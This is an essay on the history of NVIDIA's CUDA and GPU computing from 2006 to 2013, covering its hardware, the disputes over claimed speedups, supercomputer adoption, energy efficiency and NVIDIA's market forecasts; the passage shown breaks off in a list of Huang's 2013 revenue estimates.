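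The tiles are 16 by 16 because of the hardware. A 4 by 4 tile has only 16 threads, which is half a warp. An 8 by 8 tile has 64, but a multiprocessor can hold at most eight blocks at a time, so it would run 512 threads instead of 768. A 12 by 12 tile has 144 threads, which do not divide evenly into warps. A 16 by 16 tile gives each block exactly eight warps, and three blocks fill the multiprocessor. Programmers no longer had to think about triangles and textures, but they still had to know the chip well to get good speed from it.

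The benefit of shared memory depended on the task. Ian Buck of the Brook project, by then at NVIDIA, said in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* that it made the company's signal-processing library 20 times faster than a similar version written with graphics commands. Nickolls and colleagues gained only about 20 percent when multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, as expected, since the program uses each matrix entry just once. In both cases the data first had to move from the CPU's memory to the graphics card, which often wasn't worthwhile for small problems.

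### From Stanford to NVIDIA

Buck finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2004. In the same 2009 interview, he told Tom's Hardware that he had joined NVIDIA in 2005 to start CUDA, at first with one other engineer, though some accounts put his arrival in 2004. He ran the software side and worked with John Nickolls, NVIDIA's director of architecture for GPU computing, to turn the ideas in Brook into CUDA. Nickolls had earlier co-founded MasPar, which made massively parallel computers. Dally reportedly became a consultant to NVIDIA in 2003 and was its chief scientist by the time of Buck's interview.

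CUDA kept Brook's kernels but not its streams. Buck explained that he had designed Brook around what graphics chips could do at the time, so programmers had to fit their algorithms to a narrow pattern of memory access. At NVIDIA he could reconsider that design, because the company was developing the hardware and the language together. NVIDIA said in its launch announcement that the new compiler "obsoletes streaming languages for GPU computing", a category that included Brook. AMD, which had bought ATI, was still promoting Brook in 2009.

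Buck also said that many ideas from Merrimac had influenced GPUs, but he did not say which. Shared memory is the most likely candidate, since it resembles the on-chip memory of the Stanford designs.

In *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, Dally and Hanrahan went further and argued that government-funded academic research "directly led" to GPU computing. Both did much of that research, so they are not neutral judges, but Buck's career supports their claim for the programming model. The claim is weaker for the G80's unified processors, because graphics was reason enough to build them and Microsoft's Xbox 360 console already had a GPU with unified processors in 2005.

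### An "opportunistic" addition

In spring 2008, NVIDIA staff published two different accounts of the motive. Nickolls and colleagues wrote that the wish to use GPUs as more general parallel computers had motivated both the new chip architecture and CUDA. Lindholm and colleagues, including Nickolls, wrote that a primary goal had been to run vertex and pixel shaders on the same processors, and that the generality this required "opened the door" to parallel computing.

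Jonah Alben, NVIDIA's vice president of GPU engineering, gave an account closer to the second in September 2009, in a conversation that Shimpi (2009) called "unusually frank" and paraphrased in *NVIDIA's Fermi*. According to Alben, NVIDIA had seen the G80 as an opportunistic way to enable more general computing, which unified processors made relatively easy. The company expected GPU computing to become one of its strengths, but it had worked out the chip's design in 2002 and 2003, before customers could tell it what they needed. Those dates fit AnandTech's 2006 review, which reported that the G80 had taken four years and $475 million to develop.

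Alben was recalling events from several years earlier, and the wording is Shimpi's. But NVIDIA was then presenting a chip for supercomputing customers, so he had little reason to understate how early the company had planned for them. The G80's design also supports his account, because it lacked double precision and error-correcting memory, which would have been odd omissions in a chip designed mainly for scientists.

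### Consumer cards and courses

At launch, CUDA ran only on the GeForce 8800. NVIDIA (2007) announced a public beta on 16 February, recommending it for seismic processing, bioscience and financial modelling. Version 1.0 added support for cheaper consumer cards, the GeForce 8600 and 8500, according to NVIDIA's notes for that release. NVIDIA's *Download The CUDA Production Release* shows that CUDA became part of the ordinary display driver with version 1.1. From then on, anyone who bought a new GeForce card and kept its driver up to date could run CUDA programs.

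NVIDIA put CUDA on every card instead of reserving it for Tesla, the more expensive line of computing products it introduced in 2007. This meant spending money on circuits that most gamers would never use, and NVIDIA's shareholders bore the cost for years. But a student could now learn CUDA on a gaming PC and later run the same program on a much larger machine.

NVIDIA also helped teach people how to use CUDA. In 2007 David Kirk, then its chief scientist, and Wen-mei Hwu of the University of Illinois taught a semester-long course to students from computer science and other fields. Teachers elsewhere adopted the material, and a course at Georgia Tech used their slides (Kirk and Hwu, 2007). NVIDIA offered courses for professors too, so they could teach CUDA at their own universities. Undergraduates at the University of Virginia had a three-week CUDA module in a computer architecture course.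 After three lectures, they could write a correct program for k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups.

Nickolls and colleagues reported that there were tens of thousands of CUDA developers by spring 2008. Three of the four authors worked for NVIDIA and the fourth was on sabbatical there, so this is in effect the company's own count. They also listed very large speedups, including 263-fold for reconstructing images from MRI scans. These figures compare a whole GPU with sequential CPU programs, and a well-written parallel CPU program would have narrowed the gap.

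### What scientific customers asked for

Scientists who had used the G80 told NVIDIA that they needed double precision. The GT200, released in June 2008, was the company's first chip with double-precision hardware, and Shimpi reported that NVIDIA added it only because computing customers had asked. Its double-precision performance was modest. HPCwire noted that the Tesla products based on the chip delivered less than 100 gigaflops per GPU.

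NVIDIA announced the next design, Fermi, on 30 September 2009. In a white paper, NVIDIA listed the requests that had guided it:

- **Faster double precision.** Fermi ran at half its single-precision rate. In NVIDIA's early tests, double-precision programs ran up to 4.2 times faster than on the GT200.
- **Error correction.** Customers wanted to install large numbers of GPUs in data centres, and some worked with medical images or option prices.
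- **Caches.** Shared memory only helps if the programmer knows in advance which data the threads will reuse. A cache works automatically, which suits irregular problems such as sparse matrices. Fermi had a cache in each multiprocessor and another of 768 kilobytes for the whole chip.
- **More shared memory.** Each multiprocessor now had 64 kilobytes to divide between shared memory and cache, and up to 48 could be shared memory.
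- **Faster switching and atomic operations.** Users wanted the GPU to move more quickly between programs and between computing and graphics. They also wanted threads to be able to update common data with less delay.

Several of these features did not benefit games. In *Looking Beyond Graphics*, a paper NVIDIA sponsored, Halfhill (2009) said that error correction would even reduce graphics performance, so NVIDIA left it out of GeForce cards and kept it for Tesla and its Quadro workstation cards. Error correction was expensive to add because, according to HPCwire, the engineers had to completely redesign the on-chip memory and the logic that controls the external memory.

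Halfhill wrote that games were "subsidizing CUDA's development" until GPU computing could support itself. Shimpi calculated that Tesla had brought in less than 1.3 percent of NVIDIA's revenue in the latest quarter. NVIDIA justified the effort by estimating that the GPU computing market was worth about $1.1 billion a year.

The first Fermi products were not due until 2010. Sumit Gupta, a senior product manager for Tesla, told HPCwire that NVIDIA had announced the design early to give software companies and users time to prepare, and that this was "part of us becoming an HPC company." NVIDIA especially wanted to attract manufacturers and the big government supercomputing centres, most of which had not yet adopted GPU computing.

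## How well did GPUs serve supercomputing by 2012?

By November 2012, NVIDIA's GPUs were in the world's fastest supercomputer and in 49 other machines on the TOP500. Programs with plenty of regular arithmetic ran several times faster on GPUs than on CPUs. The hundredfold gains that NVIDIA and some of its customers quoted came mostly from unequal comparisons. Many large scientific programs could not yet use GPUs.

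### From Tsubame to Titan

NVIDIA's chips reached the TOP500 in November 2008 with Tsubame, a cluster at the Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech). The university had added 680 Tesla GPUs to a machine it had run since 2006. Tokyo Tech (2008) described the installation as the first in the world on this scale and said that most earlier ones had between a few and a few dozen boards. Its staff wrote a version of Linpack that ran at once on four kinds of processor, which TOP500's *TSUBAME Grid Cluster with CompView TSUBASA* lists as AMD and Intel CPUs, ClearSpeed accelerators and the GPUs. At roughly 80 gigaflops each in double precision, the GPUs supplied about a third of the machine's theoretical peak.

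| TOP500 list | Machine | NVIDIA GPUs | Linpack speed (petaflops) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Tsubame | 680 | 0.077 | 30 |
| November 2010 | Tianhe-1A | 7,168 | 2.57 | 1 |
| November 2012 | Titan | 18,688 | 17.59 | 1 |

Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, was the first Chinese system to lead the TOP500 list. It combined its GPUs with 14,336 Intel processors, and its users worked on oil exploration and aircraft design, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010*. Two more machines with NVIDIA GPUs, Nebulae in China and Tokyo Tech's new Tsubame 2.0, came third and fourth. GPUs were still rare further down the list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2010) counts ten systems with NVIDIA chips in its breakdown of accelerators, but elsewhere gives 28 with some kind of GPU technology.

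Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 18,688 nodes, or separate computers, each with one AMD processor and one NVIDIA K20X GPU. By 2012, 62 of the 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list had accelerators, and 50 of those used NVIDIA's, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2012).

All these ranks rest on Linpack, whose dense equations suit a GPU unusually well. How much other programs gained was a matter of dispute.

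### The dispute over hundredfold speed-ups

In Tokyo Tech's *Supercharging a supercomputer* (2009), Satoshi Matsuoka, who led the Tsubame project, said GPUs had sped up some applications more than a hundredfold. NVIDIA had promised speedups of that size when it launched CUDA. Some researchers published claims of speedups above 30,000-fold, which Pennycook, Hammond and colleagues at the University of Warwick called misleading.

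Twelve Intel engineers challenged such figures at a computer architecture conference in June 2010. Their paper, *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim et al., 2010), compared NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 280 with Intel's four-core Core i7-960 on 14 kernels, short programs that do the central work of larger ones. The engineers tuned most of the kernels for each chip themselves and used the best existing code for the rest. The GPU was 2.5 times faster by geometric mean, which limits the influence of any single extreme result, and about 3.6 times faster by ordinary average.

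These are ten of the 14 kernels:

| Kernel | GPU speed relative to CPU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 14.9 | The GPU's texture circuits replace a slow search |
| Bilateral filter (smooths images) | 5.7 | The GPU has circuits for exponentials |
| Scale-and-add (*ax* + *y*) | 5.3 | The GPU's memory is 4.7 times faster |
| Lattice Boltzmann (fluid flow) | 5.0 | The GPU's memory is 4.7 times faster |
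| Dense matrix multiplication | 3.9 | The GPU has more arithmetic units |
| Fast Fourier transform | 3.0 | The GPU has more arithmetic units |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 1.9 | The CPU's cache holds data that the GPU must fetch |
| Monte Carlo option pricing | 1.8 | The work needs double precision |
| Sorting | 0.8 | The CPU's larger cache halves the number of passes |
| Constraint solver (game physics) | 0.5 | The GPU is slow to synchronize all its threads |

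Earlier papers had reported gains of 114-fold for lattice Boltzmann, 50-fold for option pricing and for sparse matrices, and 40-fold for Fourier transforms. Intel obviously had an interest in smaller numbers, but most of the ratios in the table are close to what one would expect from the two chips' memory speeds and arithmetic units, so they are easier to believe than a 114-fold gain.

Andy Keane, NVIDIA's general manager for GPU computing, replied on the company's blog within days. De Maesschalck (2010) reprinted much of the reply in *Intel*. Keane was amused that a competitor had announced that NVIDIA's product was "*only* up to 14 times faster". He objected that the GTX 280 was from the previous generation, and said NVIDIA believed Intel had run the GPU programs without optimizing them. He also pointed to developers who had achieved speedups of 100 times or more.

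The complaint about the hardware was fair. bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) noted that the GPU dated from June 2008 and the CPU from October 2009, and by the time of the conference NVIDIA was selling the next generation, Fermi. The complaint about optimization is hard to reconcile with the paper, which names the published GPU codes that Intel used for matrix multiplication, sparse matrices, Fourier transforms and option pricing.

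Keane's better argument was that getting good speed from a multi-core CPU "remains in the realm of experts", so few scientists would have CPU programs as fast as Intel's. HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance* agreed that ordinary programmers might not match Intel's tuning, but noted that Intel had never called CPUs easy to program. For a scientist with an old program and time for one rewrite, the speedup over the old program is what matters, though it doesn't measure the difference between the two chips.

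In the same year, a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, partly funded by Intel, reached a conclusion close to Intel's. In *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues studied larger pieces of scientific software with less regular patterns of work. They found that adding a GPU to a computer improved performance about as much as adding one or two quad-core CPUs. They acknowledged that the result covered three kinds of computation, that some of the work was unfinished, and that they had not yet tested Fermi.

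### Where the large figures came from

The most common problem was comparing GPUs with a slow CPU program. Vuduc and his co-authors give an example using the fast multipole method, which calculates the forces among many particles by treating distant groups of them as single bodies. With two GPUs, their program ran 60.3 times faster than a standard version on one CPU core. Then they tuned the CPU version and ran it on all eight cores of the same computer, which made it 54.9 times faster than the standard version. The program with two GPUs was therefore only about 10 percent faster than the tuned CPU version, though the first figure alone would have suggested a sixtyfold gain from GPUs.

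Precision could also distort a comparison. The GTX 280 had a theoretical peak of 311 gigaflops in single precision and 78 in double, while the Core i7 had peaks of 102 and 51. The GPU's single-precision peak rises to 933 for programs that can keep some extra multiplication circuits in use. By the lower figure, a test that ran the GPU in single precision and the CPU in double would show the GPU to be about six times as fast, compared with 1.5 times if both ran in double precision. Fermi reduced this problem because double precision slowed it no more than it slowed a CPU.

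Many authors also started timing only after the data had reached the graphics card. Lee and colleagues did the same, and warned that their GPU results were therefore an upper bound. In *Where is the Data?* (2011), Gregg and Hazelwood timed the copying for eleven kernels and found that it could easily make a run 2 to 50 times longer. In one test, a GTX 480 took 175 milliseconds to receive a large array and 67 milliseconds to sort it. The scale-and-add kernel took 43 times longer on average when they included copying, more than enough to erase the GPU's fivefold lead in Intel's test. Copying barely slowed option pricing, because the GPU simulated many thousands of price paths with only 48 kilobytes of data going in and out.

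Whether copying matters depends on how long the data stays on the GPU. Vuduc and colleagues worked this out for solvers that multiply the same sparse matrix by a vector again and again. For each gigabyte of matrix, using their estimates:

1. Rearranging the matrix into a form that suits the GPU takes 2 seconds, and copying it to the card takes 1 second.
2. Each multiplication then takes about 13 milliseconds on the GPU, compared with 42 milliseconds on two quad-core CPUs.
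3. The GPU saves about 28.5 milliseconds per multiplication, so it needs about 105 multiplications to make up for the 3 seconds of preparation.

By this arithmetic, the job would have to include about 390 multiplications for the GPU to finish it in half the CPUs' time, though the paper gives 840. Standard problems typically take a few hundred, and programmers often can't tell in advance how many theirs will need. The paper adds that its estimate might be too pessimistic, since a program can overlap copying with calculation or build the matrix on the GPU in the first place.

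### Amdahl's law

Even an honest hundredfold gain on a kernel says little about a whole program, because the GPU speeds up only the part that runs on it. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain. If a fraction *p* of the original running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a program runs for 100 minutes and spends 90 of them in a kernel that a GPU runs 100 times faster, the kernel's time falls to 0.9 minutes, but the other 10 minutes remain. The program now takes 10.9 minutes, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast GPU would make it only 10 times faster. With the same 100-fold kernel speedup, the program would run just under 2 times faster if the kernel had taken half the original running time, and about 50 times faster if it had taken 99 percent.

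In a December 2011 interview (Jewett 2011, *GPUs*), Wen-mei Hwu, who had taught the early CUDA course at Illinois, said that some routines ran close to 100 times faster on GPUs, but whole applications in fields such as molecular dynamics often ran twice as fast, and sometimes three or four times as fast. He still thought the gain was worth the effort. The peak speed of new computers doubled every two years, but real applications sped up by less than 40 percent in that time. At that rate, applications would take at least four years to double in speed, and Hwu estimated eight.

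### Which programs gained

Molecular dynamics was among the clearest successes. It simulates the motion of a protein or other molecule by calculating the forces on every atom over millions of tiny time steps. Each step involves a lot of arithmetic per atom, and the atoms' positions can stay on the GPU between steps, so copying takes little time. In September 2010, The Register's *The GPU tails wag the CPU dogs at Nvidia show* reported a test of Amber, a widely used molecular dynamics program. A server with eight Tesla GPUs simulated 52 nanoseconds of motion per day, while 192 CPU cores of the Kraken supercomputer managed 46, so one GPU did the work of about 27 cores. The comparison probably overstates the GPUs' advantage a little, since dividing one molecule among 192 cores adds communication time, but a research group could afford the server, unlike a Kraken.

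Seismic imaging also ran well on GPUs, and oil companies such as Hess adopted them for it. The programs simulate how sound waves travel through rock, usually on regular grids and in single precision, so they benefit from fast memory and lose little from weak double precision. In November 2012, NVIDIA reported that adding K20X GPUs to a server with two Intel CPUs made SPECFEM3D, a related program that simulates earthquake waves, 10.5 times faster. It also reported speedups of 8.2 times for Amber and 17.9 times for Chroma, a particle physics program, but NVIDIA chose which programs to report.

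Dense algebra sped up less, by a factor of about four in Intel's test, but many other programs depend on it. Programmers could also get this speedup by calling a library instead of writing GPU code. Hwu thought the growing supply of such libraries was one reason many more people had begun to use GPUs in 2010.

Sparse matrices were harder for GPUs. Vuduc and his colleagues' best GPU code for multiplying them was 1.5 to 2.3 times faster than two tuned CPUs, not counting the time to copy data. Davis and Chung (2012) at Microsoft found in *SpMV* that GPU speed on this task varied greatly with the matrix and the tuning, and thought that future changes in technology might favour CPUs.

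Cholesky factorization, another way to solve sparse equations, breaks the matrix into many small dense ones. Dense matrices tend to suit GPUs, but the sizes of these change as the work proceeds and the CPU has to coordinate them, which requires frequent copying between the CPU and GPU. The Georgia Tech group's GPU version was only three times faster than a single CPU core, so the group expected a program using all eight cores to match or beat it.

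### Blue Waters

In 2011 one American supercomputing centre had to decide quickly how far to trust GPUs. Four years earlier, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, had chosen IBM to build Blue Waters, a machine funded mainly by the National Science Foundation and intended to sustain one petaflops on real scientific programs. IBM terminated the contract on 6 August 2011. NCSA's *Blue Waters Update* (2011), a joint statement with IBM, explained that IBM's technology had turned out more complex than expected. "We clearly had to do it real quickly," NCSA's director, Thom Dunning, said of the search for a replacement, as Mercer (2011) reported in *Cray replaces IBM on U. of Illinois supercomputer*.

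NCSA signed a $188 million contract with Cray that November. *NCSA Signs Up Cray for Blue Waters Redo* (Feldman, 2011) reports that two thirds of the researchers waiting to use the machine were now asking for GPUs, and that this influenced the choice. Dunning called it the one major change since 2006. Yet NCSA bought mostly CPUs, more than 49,000, along with just over 3,000 GPUs that would supply a third of the peak speed. Cray's chief executive, Peter Ungaro, said a different choice could have given the centre a much bigger machine on paper and a better TOP500 rank. NCSA thought a machine with mostly CPUs suited the current state of scientific software. DatacenterDynamics (2012) reported that it even considered staying off the TOP500. Oak Ridge, which bought from Cray at about the same time, put a GPU in every node of Titan.

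The available software supports NCSA's caution. In 2012 the centre chose ten programs to represent the work it expected, and *Updating the SPP Benchmark Suite for Extreme-Scale Systems* lists only four as having a GPU version in use: NAMD for molecular dynamics, Chroma for particle physics, GAMESS for quantum chemistry and QMCPACK for materials science. The weather forecasting program WRF and the two geophysics programs had none, though NVIDIA was advertising a GPU version of one of the geophysics programs, SPECFEM3D, by the end of that year.

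NCSA increased the number of GPU nodes from the 3,072 planned in June 2012 (Kramer, 2012) to 4,224, still only about one node in six. Its slides on the first year (Kramer, *GPU Clusters for HPC*) list molecular dynamics and particle physics programs as the ones that ran on these nodes. NCSA later reported that the GPU nodes were as busy as the others, but that relatively few applications could use them well.

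Later accounts of the decision are more dramatic. Coordinated Science Laboratory's *The GPU Computing Revolution* (2025), from the same university, describes a "controversial and high-risk" bid to build Blue Waters with "GPUs, rather than CPUs", but 22,640 of the machine's nodes had no GPU. The risk was real, however, and NCSA acknowledged "a certain amount of risk" in its newsletter after it signed with Cray.

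### Calculation per watt

Energy efficiency gave supercomputing centres a reason to buy GPUs, even if a hundredfold speedup was a myth. Hwu estimated in 2011 that a GPU offered about ten times the peak arithmetic of a CPU and six times the memory bandwidth, for 20 to 50 percent more power. Per watt, it therefore offered about eight times the peak arithmetic and five times the bandwidth. This mattered to laboratories whose buildings could supply only limited power, and to the planners of exascale machines, which were to reach a thousand petaflops.

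The advantage was smaller in complete machines, which also need CPUs, memory and a network, but it was still large. NVIDIA (2010) published the speed and power consumption of the five fastest systems in November 2010, and dividing one by the other gives the last column here:

| Machine | GPUs | Linpack speed (petaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Megaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | 7,168 | 2.507 | 4.04 | 621 |
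| Jaguar | none | 1.75 | 6.95 | 252 |
| Nebulae | 4,640 | 1.27 | 2.55 | 498 |
| Tsubame 2.0 | 4,200 | 1.192 | 1.34 | 890 |
| Hopper | none | 1.05 | 2.93 | 358 |

NVIDIA said that a machine as fast as Tianhe-1A would need more than 12 megawatts if it used only CPUs, according to eWeek's *Nvidia-Powered Tianhe-1A Supercomputer Is World's Fastest*. That estimate assumes CPUs less efficient than Jaguar's. With the efficiency of Hopper, a newer machine, a CPU-only system of that speed would need about 7 megawatts, so the GPUs saved closer to two fifths of the electricity than the two thirds implied by NVIDIA's estimate.

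Supercomputers could also be made efficient without GPUs. IBM's BlueGene/Q used large numbers of simple, low-power CPU cores, and a prototype reached 1,680 megaflops per watt in 2010, almost twice Tsubame 2.0's figure. In 2012 Titan delivered 2,143 megaflops per watt, less than 4 percent more than the 2,069 delivered by IBM's Sequoia, a full-size BlueGene/Q, according to The Register (2012). Much later, NVIDIA wrote in *The Great Flip* that the arithmetic of power consumption had made the shift to GPUs "inevitable". The 2012 figures don't support a word that strong, although NVIDIA could spread the cost of its chips over millions of gamers, while IBM's design was a specialized supercomputer.

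Linpack also overstates the energy saving for most scientists. By Hwu's figures, the processors in a node with one CPU and one GPU draw roughly 2.2 to 2.5 times as much power as a CPU alone. If both chips run at full power, a program has to speed up by at least that factor before the GPU saves any energy. Amber and Chroma easily passed that threshold in NVIDIA's tests, but an application that only doubled its speed did not.

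## Which customers did NVIDIA expect, from 2007 to early 2013?

NVIDIA expected to sell GPU computing mainly to organizations that already paid for heavy calculation, such as oil companies, banks, universities, the military and supercomputing centres. In 2009 it estimated this market at about $1.1 billion. From 2011 it promised investors much larger growth from chips for phones and tablets, and by early 2013 also from servers that stream graphics over a network.

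### Oil companies and the Hess example

Seismic processing was among the uses NVIDIA recommended when it opened CUDA to the public in February 2007. A survey crew sends sound waves into the ground and records the echoes, and a computer turns the recordings into a picture of the rock. According to slides from the American oil company Hess (2007), a typical survey covers about 1,000 square kilometres and produces around a billion recordings, or ten terabytes of data.

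Companies in this business already ran large clusters and wanted more speed than the clusters could give. CGGVeritas, which processes surveys for oil companies, had an algorithm that took about a week on 2,000 nodes. In a chapter of NVIDIA's programming book *GPU Gems 3* (2007), its engineers wrote that the algorithm had to run ten times faster to make economic sense at its full capability. Their CUDA prototype made part of the work more than ten times faster. SeismicCity, a smaller firm in Houston, replaced a system of 1,000 CPU cores with Tesla units in 2007, according to Oil and Gas Online's *SeismicCity Improves Depth Perception With NVIDIA GPU Computing Technology* (2008).

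NVIDIA's favourite example was Hess. Shimpi reproduced the company's comparison of two systems with equal performance:

| | CPU cluster | Tesla system |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 2,000 servers | 32 Tesla S1070 units |
| Cost | about $8 million | about $400,000 |
| Power | 1,200 kilowatts | 45 kilowatts |

Each S1070 contained four GPUs, so one GPU did the work of about sixteen servers.

The comparison favors the GPUs in a few ways. It leaves out the servers that the Tesla units needed as hosts. Shimpi presumed their cost was not significant, but the table implies a price of $4,000 per server, so one host for each unit would add $128,000 and reduce the saving from twentyfold to about fifteenfold. The power figure for the old cluster also looks high. Hess's slides list 781 kilowatts for a seismic cluster of 2,000 nodes, presumably the same one. At that figure, the Tesla system would use about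 a seventeenth of the old cluster's power, rather than a twenty-seventh as in NVIDIA's comparison. NVIDIA may have included cooling, which Hess listed separately.

Hess's example may not apply to much other work. Scott Morton of Hess told a 2008 workshop that one imaging method ran up to 48 times faster on a GPU, but that the gain varied for other algorithms (Oil IT Journal, *Rice University meet checks out GPU-based HPC for oil & gas*). At a later industry session, he said that memory management remained a big headache and that CUDA was easy to learn but harder to optimize (Oil IT Journal, *SEG High Performance Computing special session*). Few customers had a program that suited GPUs so well, or a chief executive who personally backed the project, as John Hess did.

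### The 2009 market estimate

When NVIDIA presented Fermi in September 2009, it also published an estimate of the total available market (TAM) for GPU computing, meaning the sales it would make if it won every suitable customer:

| Customers | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | $300 million | 27% |
| Defence | $250 million | 22% |
| Finance | $230 million | 20% |
| Supercomputing | $200 million | 18% |
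| Universities | $150 million | 13% |
| Total | $1,130 million | |

Although NVIDIA advertised Tesla with famous supercomputers, it expected more than two thirds of the money to come from oil, defence and finance.

Two accounts from the same month disagree about the period the figures cover. Shimpi wrote that they covered the next 18 months, while Halfhill gave about $1.1 billion a year. Halfhill's version is more likely, because he wrote that GPU computing was at least half as large as the market for GPUs in desktop PCs, which was worth $1.5–2.0 billion a year. Spread over 18 months, $1.13 billion comes to about $750 million a year, which is half of the desktop market only if that market was worth $1.5 billion. NVIDIA had also sponsored Halfhill's paper, so it had a chance to correct the number.

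According to Shimpi, NVIDIA looked at three things for each group of customers: the algorithms they used, how many installations like Hess's they could make, and their current budgets for computing without GPUs. NVIDIA did not publish the calculation, but the logic is fairly clear. If half the work on a bank's servers consists of pricing formulas that suit a GPU, for example, a seller of GPUs can compete for half of what the bank spends on those servers.

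But the Hess figures don't fit the totals well. Hess replaced $8 million of servers with $400,000 of Tesla units. At that ratio, NVIDIA would have to replace $6 billion of servers, or 750 clusters the size of Hess's, to earn $300 million from seismic customers. It must have assumed that most customers would save much less than Hess did, or that they would spend their savings on more computing. The second assumption isn't unreasonable for oil companies, which could always use more detailed images of the rock.

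This kind of estimate also cannot reveal a use that does not yet exist. It starts from what people already spend, so a field without a computing budget counts as zero, however well its calculations would suit the chip. In 2009, hardly anyone had a budget for training large neural networks. Applying the same method more carefully would have improved the figures for oil and finance but still left neural networks at zero. NVIDIA could have included them only by guessing that someone would start to pay for that training. But NVIDIA made the estimate to justify Fermi's computing features, not to discover new uses.

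Other documents from late 2009 describe the same customers. In *NVIDIA shows off Fermi Tesla at Supercomputing '09* (Barak, 2009), NVIDIA's Andy Keane said the company was targeting supercomputers because big money was involved. He said it was doing particularly well in oil and gas and that finance was next, though he expected finance to take "another year or so to really flip over". He also thought NVIDIA could "quite easily" have five systems in the top 50 of the TOP500 the following year. His forecast was reasonable, since three of the four fastest machines had NVIDIA GPUs by November 2010.

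NVIDIA's finance example, comparable to the Hess one, was the financial data company Bloomberg. According to *Tesla 20-Series Products* (2009), NVIDIA's slides for a December webinar, Bloomberg priced bonds with 48 GPUs that cost $144,000 instead of 2,000 CPUs that would have cost $4 million. The slides sort available and planned application software into oil and gas, molecular dynamics, video and rendering, finance, electronic design, and engineering, with no category for machine learning.

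### Tesla's early revenue

Shimpi was sceptical of the estimate. He wrote that Tesla brought in so little money that NVIDIA seemed to be "building GPUs for a world that doesn't exist", but added that NVIDIA disagreed. In March 2011, Keane gave industry analysts figures that partly supported the company. Olds reported the figures below in *Nvidia Flexes Tesla Muscles*. NVIDIA's fiscal years end in late January, so FY2011 covers roughly calendar 2010.

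| Fiscal year | Tesla revenue |
|---|---|
| FY2009 | about $10 million |
| FY2010 | $25 million |
| FY2011 | over $100 million |
| FY2012 | $200 million (expected) |

Tesla sales had quadrupled in a year despite a weak economy. But $100 million was less than 3 percent of NVIDIA's revenue and about a tenth of the market it had estimated. NVIDIA reported Tesla sales together with those of its Quadro workstation cards, so the segment results do not show whether Tesla reached $200 million in FY2012.

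Supercomputers probably accounted for more of the growth than the 2009 estimate suggests. Tianhe-1A, Nebulae and Tsubame 2.0, which all appeared in 2010, together contained about 16,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The Hess and Bloomberg examples both imply a price of roughly $3,000 per GPU, which would make those three orders worth about $48 million. Buyers on that scale surely got a discount, but even at half that price the three orders would have made up almost a quarter of Tesla's revenue for the year.

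Olds pointed out that the market was hard to measure. At least 200 million GeForce and Quadro cards could run CUDA, and NVIDIA believed about 100,000 developers were working with it. Many of them used ordinary cards, so their work did not appear in Tesla's revenue. In the accounts, a student who tried out an idea on a gaming card looked the same as someone who played games on it. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, was also trained on gaming cards.

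At its meeting for financial analysts on 8 March 2011, NVIDIA named genome sequencing, Verilog simulation (testing chip designs in software), data analytics and machine vision as emerging applications, according to Trefis' *Nvidia Analyst Day Highlights Tesla Adoption & Growth Outlook* (2011). Neural networks had their breakthrough in machine vision a year and a half later, so this was the closest NVIDIA came to naming the right market. But most vision programs of the time did not use deep networks, and Trefis mentions no estimate of what any of the four uses might be worth. Olds similarly expected companies to buy GPUs for predictive analytics, which uses past data to forecast things like sales, and thought "the sky is the limit".

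### Phones and tablets

Most of the optimism at that analyst meeting concerned Tegra, NVIDIA's line of mobile chips. A Tegra chip combined a CPU based on designs by the British company ARM with a small GPU and the other circuits a phone or tablet needed. Bicheno (2011), in *NVIDIA analyst day fails to convince*, described "much bullish talk" about Tegra and reported that NVIDIA's shares fell 4.5 percent that day.

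Jen-Hsun Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder and chief executive, explained the plan in his April 2011 letter to stakeholders, which opens NVIDIA's *2011 Annual Review* (2011). He argued that after 30 years centred on the PC, phones and tablets would become people's most personal computers. He expected the world to be buying 2.5 billion phones a year within a few years, each of them a computer. NVIDIA's opportunity would therefore grow sixfold, to "a total addressable market of some $30 billion". That is about 27 times NVIDIA's 2009 estimate for GPU computing.

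Huang wrote about Tesla under the heading of scientific discovery. His examples were weather prediction, new materials, medical scans and the Tianhe-1A supercomputer, and he gave no market figure for them. He did, however, trace the two businesses to one idea. According to the letter, NVIDIA had set out "half a decade ago" to build parallel and mobile processors because it believed power would limit both large data centres and handheld devices. Huang was recalling this five years later, but the belief about data centres held up well.

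In the letter, Huang also predicted that people would hold up a phone to a Chinese menu and see it translated instantly. Phones later gained this ability, and the software came to rely on neural networks. In 2011, Huang saw such translation as a reason to put a faster and more efficient chip into the phone, and he did not connect it with Tesla or with large computers that might train the software.

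NVIDIA also invested in its mobile strategy by buying Icera, a maker of modem chips, in mid-2011. It wanted to combine a processor and a modem in one product and sell to more phone makers. *NVIDIA CEO* (De Maesschalck, 2011) reported that in September Huang expected Tegra to become much bigger than the GeForce business. Huang said that 100 million devices needed mobile processors that year, that the market could grow to a billion, and that Qualcomm was his only serious rival.

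### Streaming graphics from data centres

By January 2013, NVIDIA had added a second large hope, GRID. With GRID, a server full of GPUs runs a game or a design program, compresses each picture it draws, and sends it over the network to a tablet, television or cheap PC. That device only has to display the picture and send back the user's commands. NVIDIA compared the idea to Netflix. *Mobile. Cloud. Games* (Huang, 2013), the slides for Huang's talk at that month's Consumer Electronics Show, describes a rack of 20 servers with 240 GPUs and a speed of 200 teraflops, which it equates to about 700 Xbox 360 consoles.

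Huang told investors what he thought these businesses could be worth on 19 March 2013, during NVIDIA's annual GPU conference. Hollister (2013), in *How Nvidia plans to oust Intel and power nearly every device you own*, reported two figures:

- **$10 billion for Tegra.** This covered tablets and smartphones for LTE, the fast mobile networks that were then spreading. Huang estimated that there would be 500 million LTE devices on the market by 2017.
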